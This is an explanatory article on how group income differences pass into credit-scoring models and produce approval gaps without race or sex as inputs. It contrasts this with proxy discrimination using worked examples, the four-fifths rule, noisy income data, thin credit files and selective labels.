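# How income gaps between groups pass into lending models, and how this differs from proxy discrimination

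## How a lending model works and what it means to leave out race or sex

A credit model is a statistical rule that uses what a lender knows about an applicant to estimate the chance that they will fail to repay. Lenders use these models to approve or refuse loans and to set interest rates. The law in the United States and many other countries forbids lenders to base these decisions on race or sex, and lenders generally comply by keeping both out of the model. Approval rates still differ between groups, in some markets by a lot. One possible cause is that the groups have different incomes and the model applies the same income rule to everyone. Another is proxy discrimination, where the model relies on a correlated feature, such as neighbourhood, because that feature stands in for race or sex. Both can occur in the same model, and approval rates alone are not enough to tell them apart.

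### From old loans to new decisions

To build a credit model, a lender starts with records of past loans. Each record contains features, which are facts the lender had on the day of the application (income, existing debts, payment history, the amount requested), and a label, which shows whether the borrower repaid or defaulted.

*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) uses a file of this kind from a large US online platform, where software approves and prices personal loans with no human involvement. The file covers 79,251 three-year loans from 2019, with the full set of risk features and each borrower's monthly repayments. The platform also supplied 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023, some of which it had refused. A refused application has features but no label, because no loan was made and so there was no repayment to observe. The model is therefore trained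 on people the lender accepted in the past.

Mortgage lenders use a fairly short list of features. Lewis-Faupel and Tenev (2024), in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending*, name three of the most common. The credit score comes from a credit reporting agency. The loan-to-value ratio is the debt secured on the home divided by the home's value, so a smaller down payment raises it. The debt-to-income ratio is the applicant's debt payments divided by income. Income often enters a model as the denominator of this ratio.

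Next comes the fitting. The lender picks a formula with adjustable weights, and a computer searches for the weights under which the formula's estimates best match the labels. In logistic regression, a standard method for credit scoring, the estimated risk of default is

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ))

where x₁ to xₖ are the applicant's features and the b's are the weights. A negative weight on income means that a higher income lowers the estimate. Many newer models add up hundreds of small decision trees instead. Coots and colleagues used a method of that sort, XGBoost, to build their own version of the platform's model, because the platform withheld its actual risk scores. The trees can capture more complicated patterns than a weighted sum can, but the principle is the same: a feature earns influence if it helps to predict default. Why it helps plays no part in the calculation.

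The lender turns an estimate into a decision by setting a cut-off and refusing applicants whose predicted risk of default is above it. With a cut-off of 10%, an applicant whose estimated risk is 8% gets the loan and one at 12% does not. Lenders often add fixed requirements on single features. In 2018 and 2019, the years that Lewis-Faupel and Tenev studied, the two largest government-sponsored buyers of US mortgages required a credit score of at least 620, and lenders were much more likely to refuse applicants whose debt-to-income ratio exceeded 50%. Many lenders also use the estimate to set the price. The platform in the Coots audit aimed for a higher return on riskier loans, so a borrower just below the cut-off paid more than one far below it.

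### What a blind model leaves out

A protected attribute is a characteristic on which the law forbids a lender to base decisions. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) compares the two US statutes that define most of these attributes for lending. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Housing Act both cover race, colour, religion, national origin and sex. The credit statute adds age, marital status and the receipt of public assistance, among others, while the housing statute adds disability and familial status. Neither statute lists income itself, although public assistance is a kind of income.

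A blind model does not use the protected attribute as an input. This guarantees only that two applicants with identical features get identical estimates, whatever their race or sex. As Coots and colleagues point out, an auditor who adjusts for every feature such a model uses will find, correctly, that race has no further effect on its decisions. The auditor gets this result because the lender left race out of the inputs. It does not show whether the features differ between groups or why they have the weights they do.

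In much of US consumer lending, race and sex are missing from the lender's records as well as from the model. Card issuers and car-loan companies may not ask applicants their race, except in voluntary questions for compliance checks. Mortgage lenders are the exception, because the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires many of them to ask for race, ethnicity and sex and report the answers, even though they may not use them in the decision. For other loans, an auditor has to estimate race, usually with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines a person's surname and address with census data to give the probability that they belong to each racial group. The platform in the Coots audit used this method for race and used first names to estimate sex.

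### Approval gaps and adverse impact ratios

A group's approval rate is the share of its applicants whom the lender approves. Two measures are common for comparing groups. The approval gap, which Chen and colleagues call the demographic disparity, is one group's approval rate minus another's, in percentage points. The adverse impact ratio is a group's approval rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate, though auditors often fix the comparison group in advance, as men or non-Hispanic White applicants.

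Chen and colleagues give a toy example of a town with two neighbourhoods, one where everyone has a high income and one where everyone has a low income. The high-income neighbourhood is home to 70 of the 100 applicants of race *a* and 30 of the 100 applicants of race *b*. The lender approves everyone with a high income and no one with a low income. It therefore approves 70% of race *a* applicants and 30% of race *b* applicants, which gives an approval gap of 40 percentage points and an adverse impact ratio of 30/70, or about 0.43.

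That ratio is far below 0.8, the level under which a common rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, treats a ratio as a warning sign. The rule comes from hiring. In 1978 four US federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under these guidelines, a selection rate for one group that was below four-fifths of the highest group's rate would generally count as evidence of adverse impact. The guidelines allowed exceptions in both directions, for instance where the numbers were small. Analysts later applied the threshold to credit, where it remains a convention for deciding which models to examine more closely.

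The gap between two groups' approval rates and the ratio of those rates can give rather different impressions of the same lender. Approval rates of 90% and 80% are 10 points apart and have a ratio of 0.89, which passes the four-fifths rule. Rates of 20% and 10% are also 10 points apart, but their ratio is 0.5, which fails. Even the first case looks worse when refusal rates are compared, because the second group's rate is 20%, twice the first group's 10%.

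Both measures also require knowing each applicant's group. Suppose an auditor of the toy town does not know anyone's race and assigns each applicant the most common race in their neighbourhood. Everyone in the rich neighbourhood then counts as *a* and everyone in the poor one as *b*, so the measured gap is 100 points when the true gap is 40. If the auditor instead counts each applicant in the rich neighbourhood as 70% *a* and 30% *b*, and does the reverse in the poor one, the measured gap is the correct 40 points, because approval within each neighbourhood does not depend on race. On real mortgage data, Chen and colleagues found that assigning each applicant to a single group generally overstated the gap, while weighting tended to understate it.

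A more basic limitation, which better data on race would not fix, is that a low ratio may simply reflect differences in creditworthiness, as Coots and colleagues stress. Income is an obvious place to look for such differences.

### How far incomes differ

Median household income in the United States was $87,460 in 2025, according to the Census Bureau's *Income, Poverty and Health Insurance Coverage in the United States* (2026). *Household income hits record, but lower earners lose ground* (Contreras, 2026) reports the medians by race from the same release: $126,300 for Asian households, $91,930 for White, $73,260 for Hispanic and $59,980 for Black. The typical Black household thus had about 65% of the typical White household's income, and the typical Hispanic household about 80%.

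Individual pay is a better measure than household income for comparing men with women, since couples pool their incomes. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers* (2026), women working full time had median earnings of $1,127 a week in the third quarter of 2026 and men had $1,352, a ratio of 83.4%. The Center for American Progress (2026), in *Amid Rising Costs, the Gender Wage Gap Deepens Affordability Challenges for Women*, puts the ratio at 84 cents on the dollar for people who worked full time throughout 2025. The gap between Black and White workers was wider among men, with Black men's median earnings at 74.6% of White men's and Black women's at 87.4% of White women's.

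The income gap that matters for lending is the difference between two groups across their whole income distributions, because a lender's cut-off may not fall at the median. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Quartiles and selected deciles of usual weekly earnings* (2026) allows this comparison at five points. Each column gives the weekly earnings below which the stated share of full-time workers falls.

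| Group | 10% | 25% | 50% (median) | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | $683 | $899 | $1,352 | $2,095 | $3,253 |
| Women | $597 | $787 | $1,127 | $1,729 | $2,610 |
| Asian | $690 | $994 | $1,633 | $2,603 | $3,850 |
| White | $659 | $874 | $1,261 | $1,949 | $2,991 |
| Black | $554 | $732 | $1,012 | $1,483 | $2,104 |
| Hispanic | $588 | $741 | $981 | $1,427 | $2,094 |

Earnings differ between groups across the whole distribution, and the gaps are wider at the top. Black workers earn 84% of what White workers earn at the lowest point compared, 80% at the median and 70% at the highest point. Women's earnings as a share of men's fall from 87% at the lowest point to 80% at the highest. Comparing only medians can hide most of a gap. Black women's median is 95.6% of Black men's, but at the 90th percentile Black women earn $1,846 and Black men $2,393, a ratio of 77%.

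This matters once a lender sets a minimum income. If the minimum is $874 a week, a level chosen so that 75% of White workers meet it, about 62% of Black workers also do, assuming earnings are spread evenly between the published points. The ratio of the Black share to the White share is 0.83. If the minimum is $1,949, the shares are 25% of White workers and roughly 14% of Black workers, and the ratio is 0.55. The gap barely changes, from 13 to 11 percentage points, but the lower minimum passes the four-fifths rule and the higher one fails it by a wide margin.

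These numbers describe workers and households in general rather than loan applicants, and the earnings figures leave out part-time and self-employed people. Lewis-Faupel and Tenev found that non-Hispanic White and Asian people were over-represented among mortgage applicants relative to their share of the population, while the other groups were under-represented. The income gap among a lender's applicants may therefore be larger or smaller than the national one. People with lower incomes also ask for smaller mortgages, so debt-to-income ratios can differ less between groups than incomes do.

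### An income rule or a stand-in for the group

An income gap between groups leads to an approval gap when income predicts repayment. This can happen even if the model doesn't use group membership, directly or indirectly. The model treats a Black and a White applicant with the same income and debts alike, but Black applicants are less likely to have the income needed for approval. Proxy use differs because a feature gets at least part of its weight from indicating which group an applicant probably belongs to. Two people with the same finances can then get different estimates because, for example, one of them lives where most residents are Black.

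The two are hard to tell apart from outside, as the toy town shows. The lender there decided on income, but income and neighbourhood coincide perfectly. A lender who approved by address to favour race *a* would therefore have made the same 200 decisions, with the same 40-point gap and the same ratio of 0.43.

Removing race from the data prevents neither an approval gap that comes from income nor proxy discrimination. If the gap comes from income, the model was not relying on race, and without the race column it applies the same income rule to the same unequal incomes. If past defaults differed between groups for reasons that the financial features miss, removing race takes away the most direct way to predict that difference, but fitting will put weight on any remaining features that track race closely enough to help. Ordinary data contain such features. Auditors can estimate race from a surname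 and an address. A lender would have trouble defending surnames as an input, but much of what it might record about an applicant varies with where that person lives.

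## How an income gap becomes an approval gap when no feature stands in for group

To isolate the effect of income, suppose groups A and B each send a lender 1,000 applicants. High-income applicants make up 70% of group A and 40% of group B. In both groups, 5% of high-income applicants and 15% of low-income applicants would default.

| Group | High income | of whom would default | Low income | of whom would default |
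|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 35 | 300 | 45 |
| B | 400 | 20 | 600 | 90 |

In the income-only case, default depends only on income. Overall, 8% of group A and 11% of group B would default, and the rates differ only because a larger share of B's members have low incomes. Someone who knows an applicant's income learns nothing more about the risk from the applicant's group.

An accurate blind model that uses income as an input predicts a 5% risk for every high-income applicant and a 15% risk for every low-income one. With a cut-off of 8.5%, the lender approves all the high-income applicants and refuses all the low-income ones. Because 70% of group A and 40% of group B have high incomes, the lender approves 70% of A and 40% of B, an approval gap of 30 percentage points and an adverse impact ratio of 0.57.

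The lender can arrive at this cut-off without preferring either group. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, derive the best cut-off from the costs and benefits of each outcome. If the lender earns $850 on a repaid loan and loses $9,150 on a default, it breaks even at a default risk of 850/(850 + 9,150), or 8.5%. It can expect to make $350 on a high-income applicant and lose $650 on a low-income one, whichever group they belong to.

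### A feature that predicts group and gets no weight

Suppose the lender also records whether applicants live in neighbourhood S, which is home to 80% of B and 20% of A at every income level. S has high proxy capacity, meaning that it predicts group membership well. If the lender guessed B for everyone in S and A for everyone else, it would be right 80% of the time. S also predicts default on its own, since 104 of the 1,000 applicants in S would default, compared with 86 of the 1,000 elsewhere.

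That difference disappears among people with the same income:

| | Live in S | Live elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 23 of 460 default (5%) | 32 of 640 default (5%) |
| Low income | 81 of 540 default (15%) | 54 of 360 default (15%) |

Residents of S default more often only because more of them have low incomes, and the model already includes income. A logistic regression fitted to these 2,000 records gives high income a weight of −1.21 and S a weight of exactly zero. In a real file of that size, chance would move the weight on S up or down by about 0.16. An error that large would raise a 5% estimate to about 6%, which is still below the cut-off. Such errors shrink as the file grows. The result depends on accurate income data, because S would help predict default if incomes were missing or badly recorded.

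Gillis and Spiess (2019), in *Big Data and Discrimination*, simulated a case of this kind with many more features. They built artificial borrowers from Boston-area mortgage applications from 1990 and generated defaults so that race had no direct effect. They trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on 2,000 of these borrowers with about fifty features each. Predicted risk differed between White, Black and Hispanic borrowers, and leaving race out of the model changed the differences very little. Also leaving out the ten features most correlated with race narrowed the differences but did not remove them.

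### The approval rate as a share of a distribution

The same reasoning works for any number of features, because the model reduces them all to one predicted risk. A group's approval rate is the share of its applicants whose predicted risk is no higher than the cut-off:

approval rate of group g = P( p(X) ≤ c | group g )

Here p(X) is the predicted risk of an applicant drawn at random from the group, and c is the cut-off. Two groups with the same cut-off have different approval rates whenever different shares of their applicants have a predicted risk below it.

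With only two income levels, any cut-off from 5% to just under 15% produces the same 30-point gap. Below 5% the lender refuses everyone, and from 15% upwards it approves everyone, so the gap is zero either way. Real incomes vary continuously, so every move of the cut-off changes the result.

If risk falls steadily as income rises and depends on nothing else, a maximum risk amounts to a minimum income, m. Suppose too that incomes in each group follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The approval rate is then

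1 − Φ( (m − μ) / σ )

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations from its mean. Let the mean be 70 (thousand dollars) in group A and 60 in group B, with a standard deviation of 20 in both. A minimum of 50 is one standard deviation below A's mean and half a standard deviation below B's, so the lender approves 84% of A and 69% of B.

| Minimum income | A approved | B approved | Gap in points | Approval ratio (B/A) | Refusal ratio (B/A) |
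|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 93% | 84% | 9 | 0.90 | 2.4 |
| 50 | 84% | 69% | 15 | 0.82 | 1.9 |
| 60 | 69% | 50% | 19 | 0.72 | 1.6 |
| 65 | 60% | 40% | 20 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| 80 | 31% | 16% | 15 | 0.51 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 7% | 2% | 4 | 0.34 | 1.05 |

### What the cut-off does to the gap

As the lender raises the minimum income, the approval gap in percentage points first grows and then shrinks. It is largest when the minimum is 65, halfway between the two group means, where the bell curves cross. Below 65, more members of B than of A have incomes just above the minimum, so raising it disqualifies more members of B, and above 65 the reverse is true.

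The approval ratio in the table falls as the minimum rises. When the minimum rises from 60 to 80, A keeps 45% of its approvals and B keeps 32%. A lender could therefore pass the four-fifths rule at a minimum of 50 and fail it at 60, with the same applicants and risk estimates.

Hickman, Kuruzovich and colleagues (2023), in *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly*, found the same pattern in hiring. They trained models to predict which of 2,501 applicants for US service jobs an employer would pass to the next stage. For models based on questionnaire answers, the average ratio of Black to White selection rates was 0.69 when the models passed half of all applicants and 0.56 when they passed a tenth.

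The relative gap in refusals moves the opposite way, shrinking as the minimum rises. At a minimum of 40 the lender refuses B 2.4 times as often as A, and at 100 it refuses the two groups almost equally often. American Banker's *What the government gets wrong about fair lending* argues that US regulators expected looser standards to shrink the large relative differences in refusal rates, when looser standards tend to widen them.

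US mortgage lending, where lenders approve most applicants, resembles the top of the table. *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) uses about 89,000 applications for home-purchase loans in New York State in 2022. Lenders refused 9.5% of White applicants and 17.0% of Black applicants, so the Black-to-White refusal ratio was 1.8 and the approval ratio was 0.92. Mean income was $204,500 for White applicants and $143,600 for Black applicants. Black applicants also had higher average loan-to-value ratios (86.7% against 79.0%) and slightly higher average debt-to-income ratios (39.1% against 36.2%). These averages alone can't show how much of the approval gap came from income.

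The income a borrower needs can also rise without any lender changing its rules. Lenders limit debt payments relative to income, so higher home prices and interest rates raise the minimum income needed for a given house. According to the Harvard Joint Center for Housing Studies, a household needed an income of $66,000 to afford the median-priced US home in 2020 and over $120,000 at the end of 2025.

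Such a rise would leave Black full-time workers at most half as likely as White full-time workers to earn enough, down from about 70% as likely, based on the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2026 earnings figures. Those figures are for individuals, though, and many buyers pool two incomes.

### Unequal spread

Two groups with the same average income can still have different approval rates. Suppose income averages 65 in both groups, with a standard deviation of 15 in A and 25 in B. If the minimum income is 50, 84% of A and 73% of B qualify. If it is 80, 16% of A and 27% of B qualify. B has more people far from the average in both directions, so its approval rate is lower than A's when the minimum is below the average and higher when the minimum is above it.

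*On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) proves a general version of this for normal distributions. If two groups have the same mean and a common threshold selects fewer than half of all candidates, the group with the wider spread is selected at a higher rate. In the paper, the extra spread comes from noisier assessment of one group rather than from real differences between people, but the formula for the share above the threshold is the same.

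Usually both the mean and the spread differ. The next table shows the approval ratio for three values of B's standard deviation, with the means again at 70 and 60 and A's standard deviation still at 20.

| Minimum income | B's standard deviation 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| 60 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 80 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.82 |

High minimums hurt the poorer group much more when its incomes are less spread out. When its incomes are more spread out, the approval ratio first falls and then recovers as the lender raises the minimum. Looser standards therefore tend to raise the approval ratio, but not always. In the last column, lowering the minimum from 100 to 80 reduces it.

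US mortgage borrowers look more like the first of these columns. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2018) describes 9.4 million mortgages made from 2009 to 2013. Non-Hispanic White borrowers had a mean income of $110,000 and a standard deviation of $73,000, compared with $91,000 and $61,000 for Black borrowers. The Black mean, median and standard deviation were each about 83% of the White figure, as they would be if the whole distribution were scaled down. If the same ratio holds at every income level, a $100,000 minimum is about as hard for Black borrowers to meet as a $121,000 minimum would be for White borrowers. These figures cover only people who obtained mortgages, and the applicants whom lenders refused may have looked different. The spread of incomes also helps determine which groups gain when a lender adopts a more flexible model.

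### Why rebalancing the training data does not close the gap

In the income-only case, retraining the model on a balanced file would not close the approval gap. Such gaps are commonly attributed to unbalanced training data, in which group B was scarce or its members were poorer.

Suppose the lender resamples its old loans, drawing at random within each income level, until 55% of each group in the file has a high income. Group and income are now unrelated in the file, and both groups default at the same overall rate, 9.5%. But 5% of high-income borrowers and 15% of low-income borrowers still default, because resampling changed the number of loans at each income level, not their outcomes. The retrained model therefore makes the same two estimates as before. The incomes of new applicants haven't changed either, so the lender again approves 70% of A and 40% of B.

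The file could even leave out group B. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that when a protected attribute adds no predictive power, a model trained on only one group will in principle work for everyone, given enough examples.

Covariate shift is a change in the mix of features that leaves the relation between features and outcome intact. Maximum likelihood, the usual way to fit a logistic regression, picks the weights that make the observed outcomes most probable. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) proves that, if the model's formula can represent the true relation, no other method does better under covariate shift by more than a constant factor, including methods that reweight the data to resemble the new population.

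The income mix still affects how many loans the lender needs. The error in the theorem is proportional to Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n, where n is the number of training loans. I_S and I_T measure how much information one loan from the training population and one from the target population give about the model's weights. With two income levels, the trace (Tr) is the sum, over both levels, of the level's share of the target population divided by its share of the training file. For a model trained on A and used on B, that is 0.4/0.7 + 0.6/0.3, or about 2.57. For a model trained and used on B, it is 2. The lender would need about 29% more loans from A than from B to predict as accurately for B, but with enough loans both models arrive at the same rule.

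Hickman and colleagues tried a stronger kind of rebalancing on their hiring data. They duplicated successful Black and Hispanic applicants, or generated artificial ones, until every group in the training data had the same pass rate. Unlike resampling by income, this changes the link between features and outcomes, so it should change the model, but the effect was small. In the most accurate model, the ratio of Black to White selection rates rose from 0.715 to 0.747, and accuracy fell from 70.6% to 69.3%.

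Changing who applies can change the gap between groups a great deal. Gillis and Spiess applied one trained model to two sets of simulated borrowers, one from Suffolk County, which includes the more urban parts of the Boston area, and one from more rural parts. Predicted risks were similar across racial groups in the rural set but quite different in the Suffolk County set.

### The assumptions behind the argument

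The resampling argument requires a well-specified model, meaning one whose formula can represent the true relation between income and default. In an extreme case of misspecification, the formula has no income term and gives everyone the same estimate of default risk. Trained on group A, the model estimates 8%, so a lender with a cut-off of 8.5% approves everybody. Trained on group B, it estimates 11%, and the lender refuses everybody.

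Fitting a straight line to a curved relation is a milder failure of the same sort. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) explains that an over-constrained model may fit well only in some regions of the data, and that giving more weight to the examples most like the target population then helps. A lender with a rigid formula and few low-income borrowers in its file might improve its estimates for group B by giving those borrowers more weight. The approval gap could then shrink or grow, depending on whether the old estimates were too high or too low.

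The default labels also have to be accurate. If a lender gave late payers in group A time to catch up but recorded late payers in group B as defaulted, recorded default rates would differ between the groups at the same income. The model's estimates would then depend on how many loans from each group the file contained. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this label bias. It is hard to detect from the file alone, because the faulty labels are usually the only ones available.

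Finally, the file needs enough loans at every income at which people apply. Loans to group A alone can meet this condition, but loans to high earners alone can't, even if they include both groups. A lender's own decisions can leave gaps in the file. Once the lender in the example refuses all low-income applicants, it stops learning how they would have repaid. If their risk later fell from 15% to 8%, new loans wouldn't show it, and the lender would keep refusing 60% of group B and 30% of group A based on old records.

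## How unequal income data distort the rule the model learns

In the income-only case, the lender knows every applicant's income exactly. Real lenders estimate it from payslips, tax returns and bank statements, which are reliable for salaried employees but much less so for people with irregular shifts or several small jobs. If unreliable records are more common in one group, approval rates can differ between groups even when true incomes don't.

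### Shrinkage towards the average

Suppose a recorded income is the true income plus a random error that averages zero. A very high record is more likely to overstate the truth than to understate it, because few people really earn that much. A very low record is more likely to understate it. The best prediction therefore lies between the record and the average. If incomes and errors both follow bell curves, it is

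predicted income = μ + k × (recorded income − μ), where k = σ² / (σ² + τ²)

Here μ is the average income, σ is the standard deviation of true incomes and τ is the standard deviation of the errors in the records. The shrinkage factor k is the variance of true incomes divided by the variance of the records. If the records have no errors, k is 1 and the prediction equals the record. As the errors grow, k falls towards zero and every prediction moves towards the average.

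Suppose true incomes have a mean of 70 (thousand dollars) and a standard deviation of 20 in both groups, so there is no income gap. The errors in recorded income have a standard deviation of 10 in group A and 20 in group B, which makes k 0.8 for A (400/500) and 0.5 for B (400/800). For an applicant with a recorded income of 100, a lender that knows how reliable each file is will estimate a true income of 94 in group A and 85 in group B.

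| Minimum predicted income | Record needed in A | Record needed in B | A approved | B approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 82.5 | 90 | 29% | 24% |
| 60 | 57.5 | 50 | 71% | 76% |

With exact incomes, the lender would approve 31% of each group at the higher minimum and 69% at the lower one. Noise reduces a group's approvals when the minimum is above its average income and increases them when the minimum is below. In either case, the lender can refuse individuals whose true income meets the minimum. At the higher minimum, among people whose true income is at least 80, it refuses 24% of those in A and 46% of those in B.

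This lender responds to how reliable an applicant's file is and doesn't need to know the applicant's group. It would treat a member of A with poor records the same way.

A lender that can't tell accurate records from noisy ones gets the opposite result. If it fits a single line to equal numbers from both groups, k is about 0.62 for everyone. With a minimum predicted income of 80, it then approves 23% of A and 28% of B, because B's records are more spread out. With a minimum of 60, it approves 77% of A and 72% of B. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* proves that, for bell curves, correctly allowing for the noise reverses the effect of unequal spread, so the group with noisier estimates does worse when the decision-maker selects fewer than half of all candidates.

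Noise also distorts the estimates when it is equal in both groups, provided their average incomes differ. Suppose the means are again 70 for A and 60 for B, and the standard deviation is 20 for both incomes and errors. A blind model fitted to equal numbers from each group pulls everyone's estimated income towards the joint average of 65. On average it underestimates A's incomes by 2.4 and overestimates B's by the same amount, so the estimated gap is about 5 points instead of 10. If A supplies 90% of the data, the joint average is 69, and the model underestimates A's incomes by only 0.5 on average but overestimates B's by 4.5.

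Khani and Liang (2019), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, prove the general result for linear regression. When they also added noise to three real datasets, the difference in errors between groups increased in the data on school grades and crime rates, where the groups had different distributions, but not in the data on law students, where the distributions were similar.

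Equal noise therefore makes the poorer group look better off than it is, so its members default more often than a blind model predicts. A feature like neighbourhood S would then no longer get a weight of zero.

### One curve for two groups

Income may also affect default differently in each group, perhaps because one group has more family wealth to fall back on. Noisy income records can have the same effect because they make default appear to depend less on income than it does.

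Suppose the risk of default at an income of 60 is 10% in both group A and group B. Each extra 10 of income lowers the risk by 2 percentage points in A but only 1 point in B. The lender's data contain nine loans to A for every loan to B, with the same spread of incomes around 60 in each group. A straight line fitted to all the loans falls by 1.9 points for each extra 10 of income, close to A's slope.

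| Income | True risk in A | True risk in B | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 14% | 12% | 13.8% |
| 60 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 80 | 6% | 8% | 6.2% |

The consequences for group B again depend on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 13%, the model requires an income of about 44, although members of B are safe enough from 30 upwards. With a cut-off of 7%, it requires about 76, so it approves members of B with incomes between 76 and 90 who don't meet the standard. Giving the two groups equal weight would change the slope to 1.5, which fits neither group. Separate models would solve the problem, but the lender would have to use group membership to choose between them.

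A lender with few loans to low-income borrowers can misjudge their risk even when the same relationship between income and default holds for everyone. In the income-only case, low-income borrowers default 15% of the time. A lender that has made only 20 such loans has an 18% chance of seeing at most one default, in which case it would estimate the risk at 5% or less and approve all low-income applicants. If the true risk were 8%, which the lender could profitably accept, it would have a 48% chance of seeing two or more defaults and refusing all low-income applicants. Either mistake affects group B more, because 60% of its members have low incomes, compared with 30% of A.

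### Thin credit files in the US mortgage market

Credit histories also vary in how informative they are, and Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, measured the difference between groups. They linked TransUnion credit reports on 50 million anonymised US consumers, from 2009 to 2017, to property records, information on mortgage lenders and a marketing dataset. They inferred race and ethnicity from names and addresses, and grouped all minorities together. They defined low-income applicants as those in the bottom quarter by estimated income. The credit score they studied, VantageScore 3.0, leaves out income, which lenders assess separately. Their findings are therefore about noise in credit histories, and errors in income records would add further noise.

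Refused applicants have no mortgage to default on, so Blattner and Nelson checked whether each applicant, approved or refused, fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity line within two years. They measured the score's accuracy by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen person who repays above a randomly chosen person who defaults. A score that ranks people at random has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect score has an AUC of 1. The AUC was 0.863 for non-minority applicants and 0.805 for minority applicants. It was 0.868 for higher-income applicants and 0.787 for low-income ones.

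Blattner and Nelson tested whether fitting one model to all groups together makes it less accurate for minority and low-income applicants. They trained their own logistic regression, random forest and XGBoost models on 364,979 mortgage applicants, using up to 219 facts from each credit report. These models were also less accurate for minority and low-income applicants. Training a separate model for each group or giving the groups equal weight barely changed the difference in accuracy. The separate models relied on similar variables in similar ways, which suggests that one rule describes both groups fairly well.

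Differences in the contents of applicants' credit files mattered much more, accounting for 46% to 53% of the AUC gaps. VantageScore's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two credit accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. The score was also less informative about people with a serious past default, who were again about twice as common among minority applicants.

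Thin and blemished files explain about half of the problem. The rest is concentrated among people with no recorded default, and adding payday loan data did not reduce it. Blattner and Nelson suggest that minority and low-income borrowers may have more volatile incomes, which would make a first default inherently harder to predict, but their evidence for this is only suggestive.

They then estimated how the noise affects approvals, using a model of a lender that combines the credit score with other information and discounts each according to how unreliable it is. This required the default rate of borrowers who only just qualified. The Community Reinvestment Act encourages US banks to lend in lower-income areas, and banks lend more there shortly before regulators examine their compliance. Defaults on those extra loans show how risky the marginal borrowers are.

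According to the model, the noise in credit scores has a standard deviation 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. Lenders approved about 35% of minority applicants and more than 50% of non-minority applicants. Making the scores equally precise would raise the minority approval rate by 8 percentage points, closing about half the gap. Nearly half of that gain would come from lenders refusing fewer people whose true risk was acceptable.

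The same change would add only 0.8 points for low-income applicants, although the paper's abstract reports reductions of about half for disadvantaged groups in general. More precise scores would also reveal that some low-income applicants whom lenders currently approve are too risky. The data on marginal borrowers were weaker for this group too. Both estimates assume bell-shaped distributions and draw on refinancing loans in the areas the Act targets, so they may not apply to first-time buyers.

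### Bank-account data as a remedy

If thin files are a large part of the problem, better data should help more than better algorithms. Lenders increasingly use cash-flow data, meaning the deposits, balances and spending in an applicant's bank account. In May 2024, VantageScore launched a score that combines this data with credit reports, according to American Banker's *How Experian scores thin-file borrowers with cash-flow data*.

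The gains from adding cash-flow data look small so far, at least for people who already have credit histories. In *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, a study for the US research centre FinRegLab, Zhao and Cochran (2025) built models with and without cash-flow data and tested them on accounts opened in 2018 and 2019.

| Model | AUC | Approved at a 3% cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, credit reports | 0.865 | 65.2% |
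| Logistic regression, credit reports and cash flow | 0.868 | 65.7% |
| XGBoost, credit reports | 0.883 | 67.7% |
| XGBoost, credit reports and cash flow | 0.885 | 68.2% |

Changing the algorithm helped considerably more than adding bank data. But the sample contained few people with thin credit files and leaned towards higher incomes and good credit scores, so the study hardly tests the remedy on the people who need it most. Zhao and Cochran expect larger gains for them but could not confirm this. JPMorgan Chase and Capital One supported the study.

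Better information does not always raise approval rates. At the looser cut-offs that high-cost lenders use, adding cash-flow data left approval rates about the same or lowered them, and reduced approvals of people who later defaulted. The same pattern appears in the shrinkage example. If bank statements halved the errors in B's records, B's approval rate would rise from 24% to 29% at a minimum of 80, but fall from 76% to 71% at a minimum of 60.

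The evidence is more encouraging for small businesses. FinRegLab's *Sharpening the Focus* (2025) analysed about 38,000 loans from two online lenders and found particular benefits for young firms and for owners short of money. But bank data can't make a volatile income predictable. Any part of the unexplained half of the accuracy gap that volatility causes will remain.

### Refused applicants and missing outcomes

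Past refusals help keep credit files thin, because a person without loans can't build a repayment record. Blattner and Nelson call this credit score hysteresis. Refusals also leave the lender without repayment data on the people it turned down, a problem known as selective labels. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 390,644 applications from 2012 to the online lending platform LendingClub. Only 53,367 of them, or 14%, led to a loan, so the other 86% have no repayment outcome.

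How much this distorts the model depends on how the lender chose its borrowers. If it decided on income alone, its loans at each approved income are a fair sample of applicants at that income, and the data lack only the incomes it refused. If it also used information that the new model doesn't have, even its loans at approved incomes may not be representative.

Suppose half of the low-income applicants in each group have savings and default 8% of the time, while the other half default 22% of the time, which keeps the overall rate at 15%. Loan officers lend only to the savers but don't record the savings. A model fitted to these loans predicts that 8% of low-income applicants will default. That is just below the cut-off of 8.5%, so the model approves all of them, and 15% default.

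Now suppose the officers required savings only from group B and approved every low-income applicant from group A. In the resulting data, low-income borrowers from B default 8% of the time and those from A 15%, although the applicants were equally risky. The unfair standard makes B look safer than A. A model trained on repayment data can therefore counteract past discrimination as well as preserve it.

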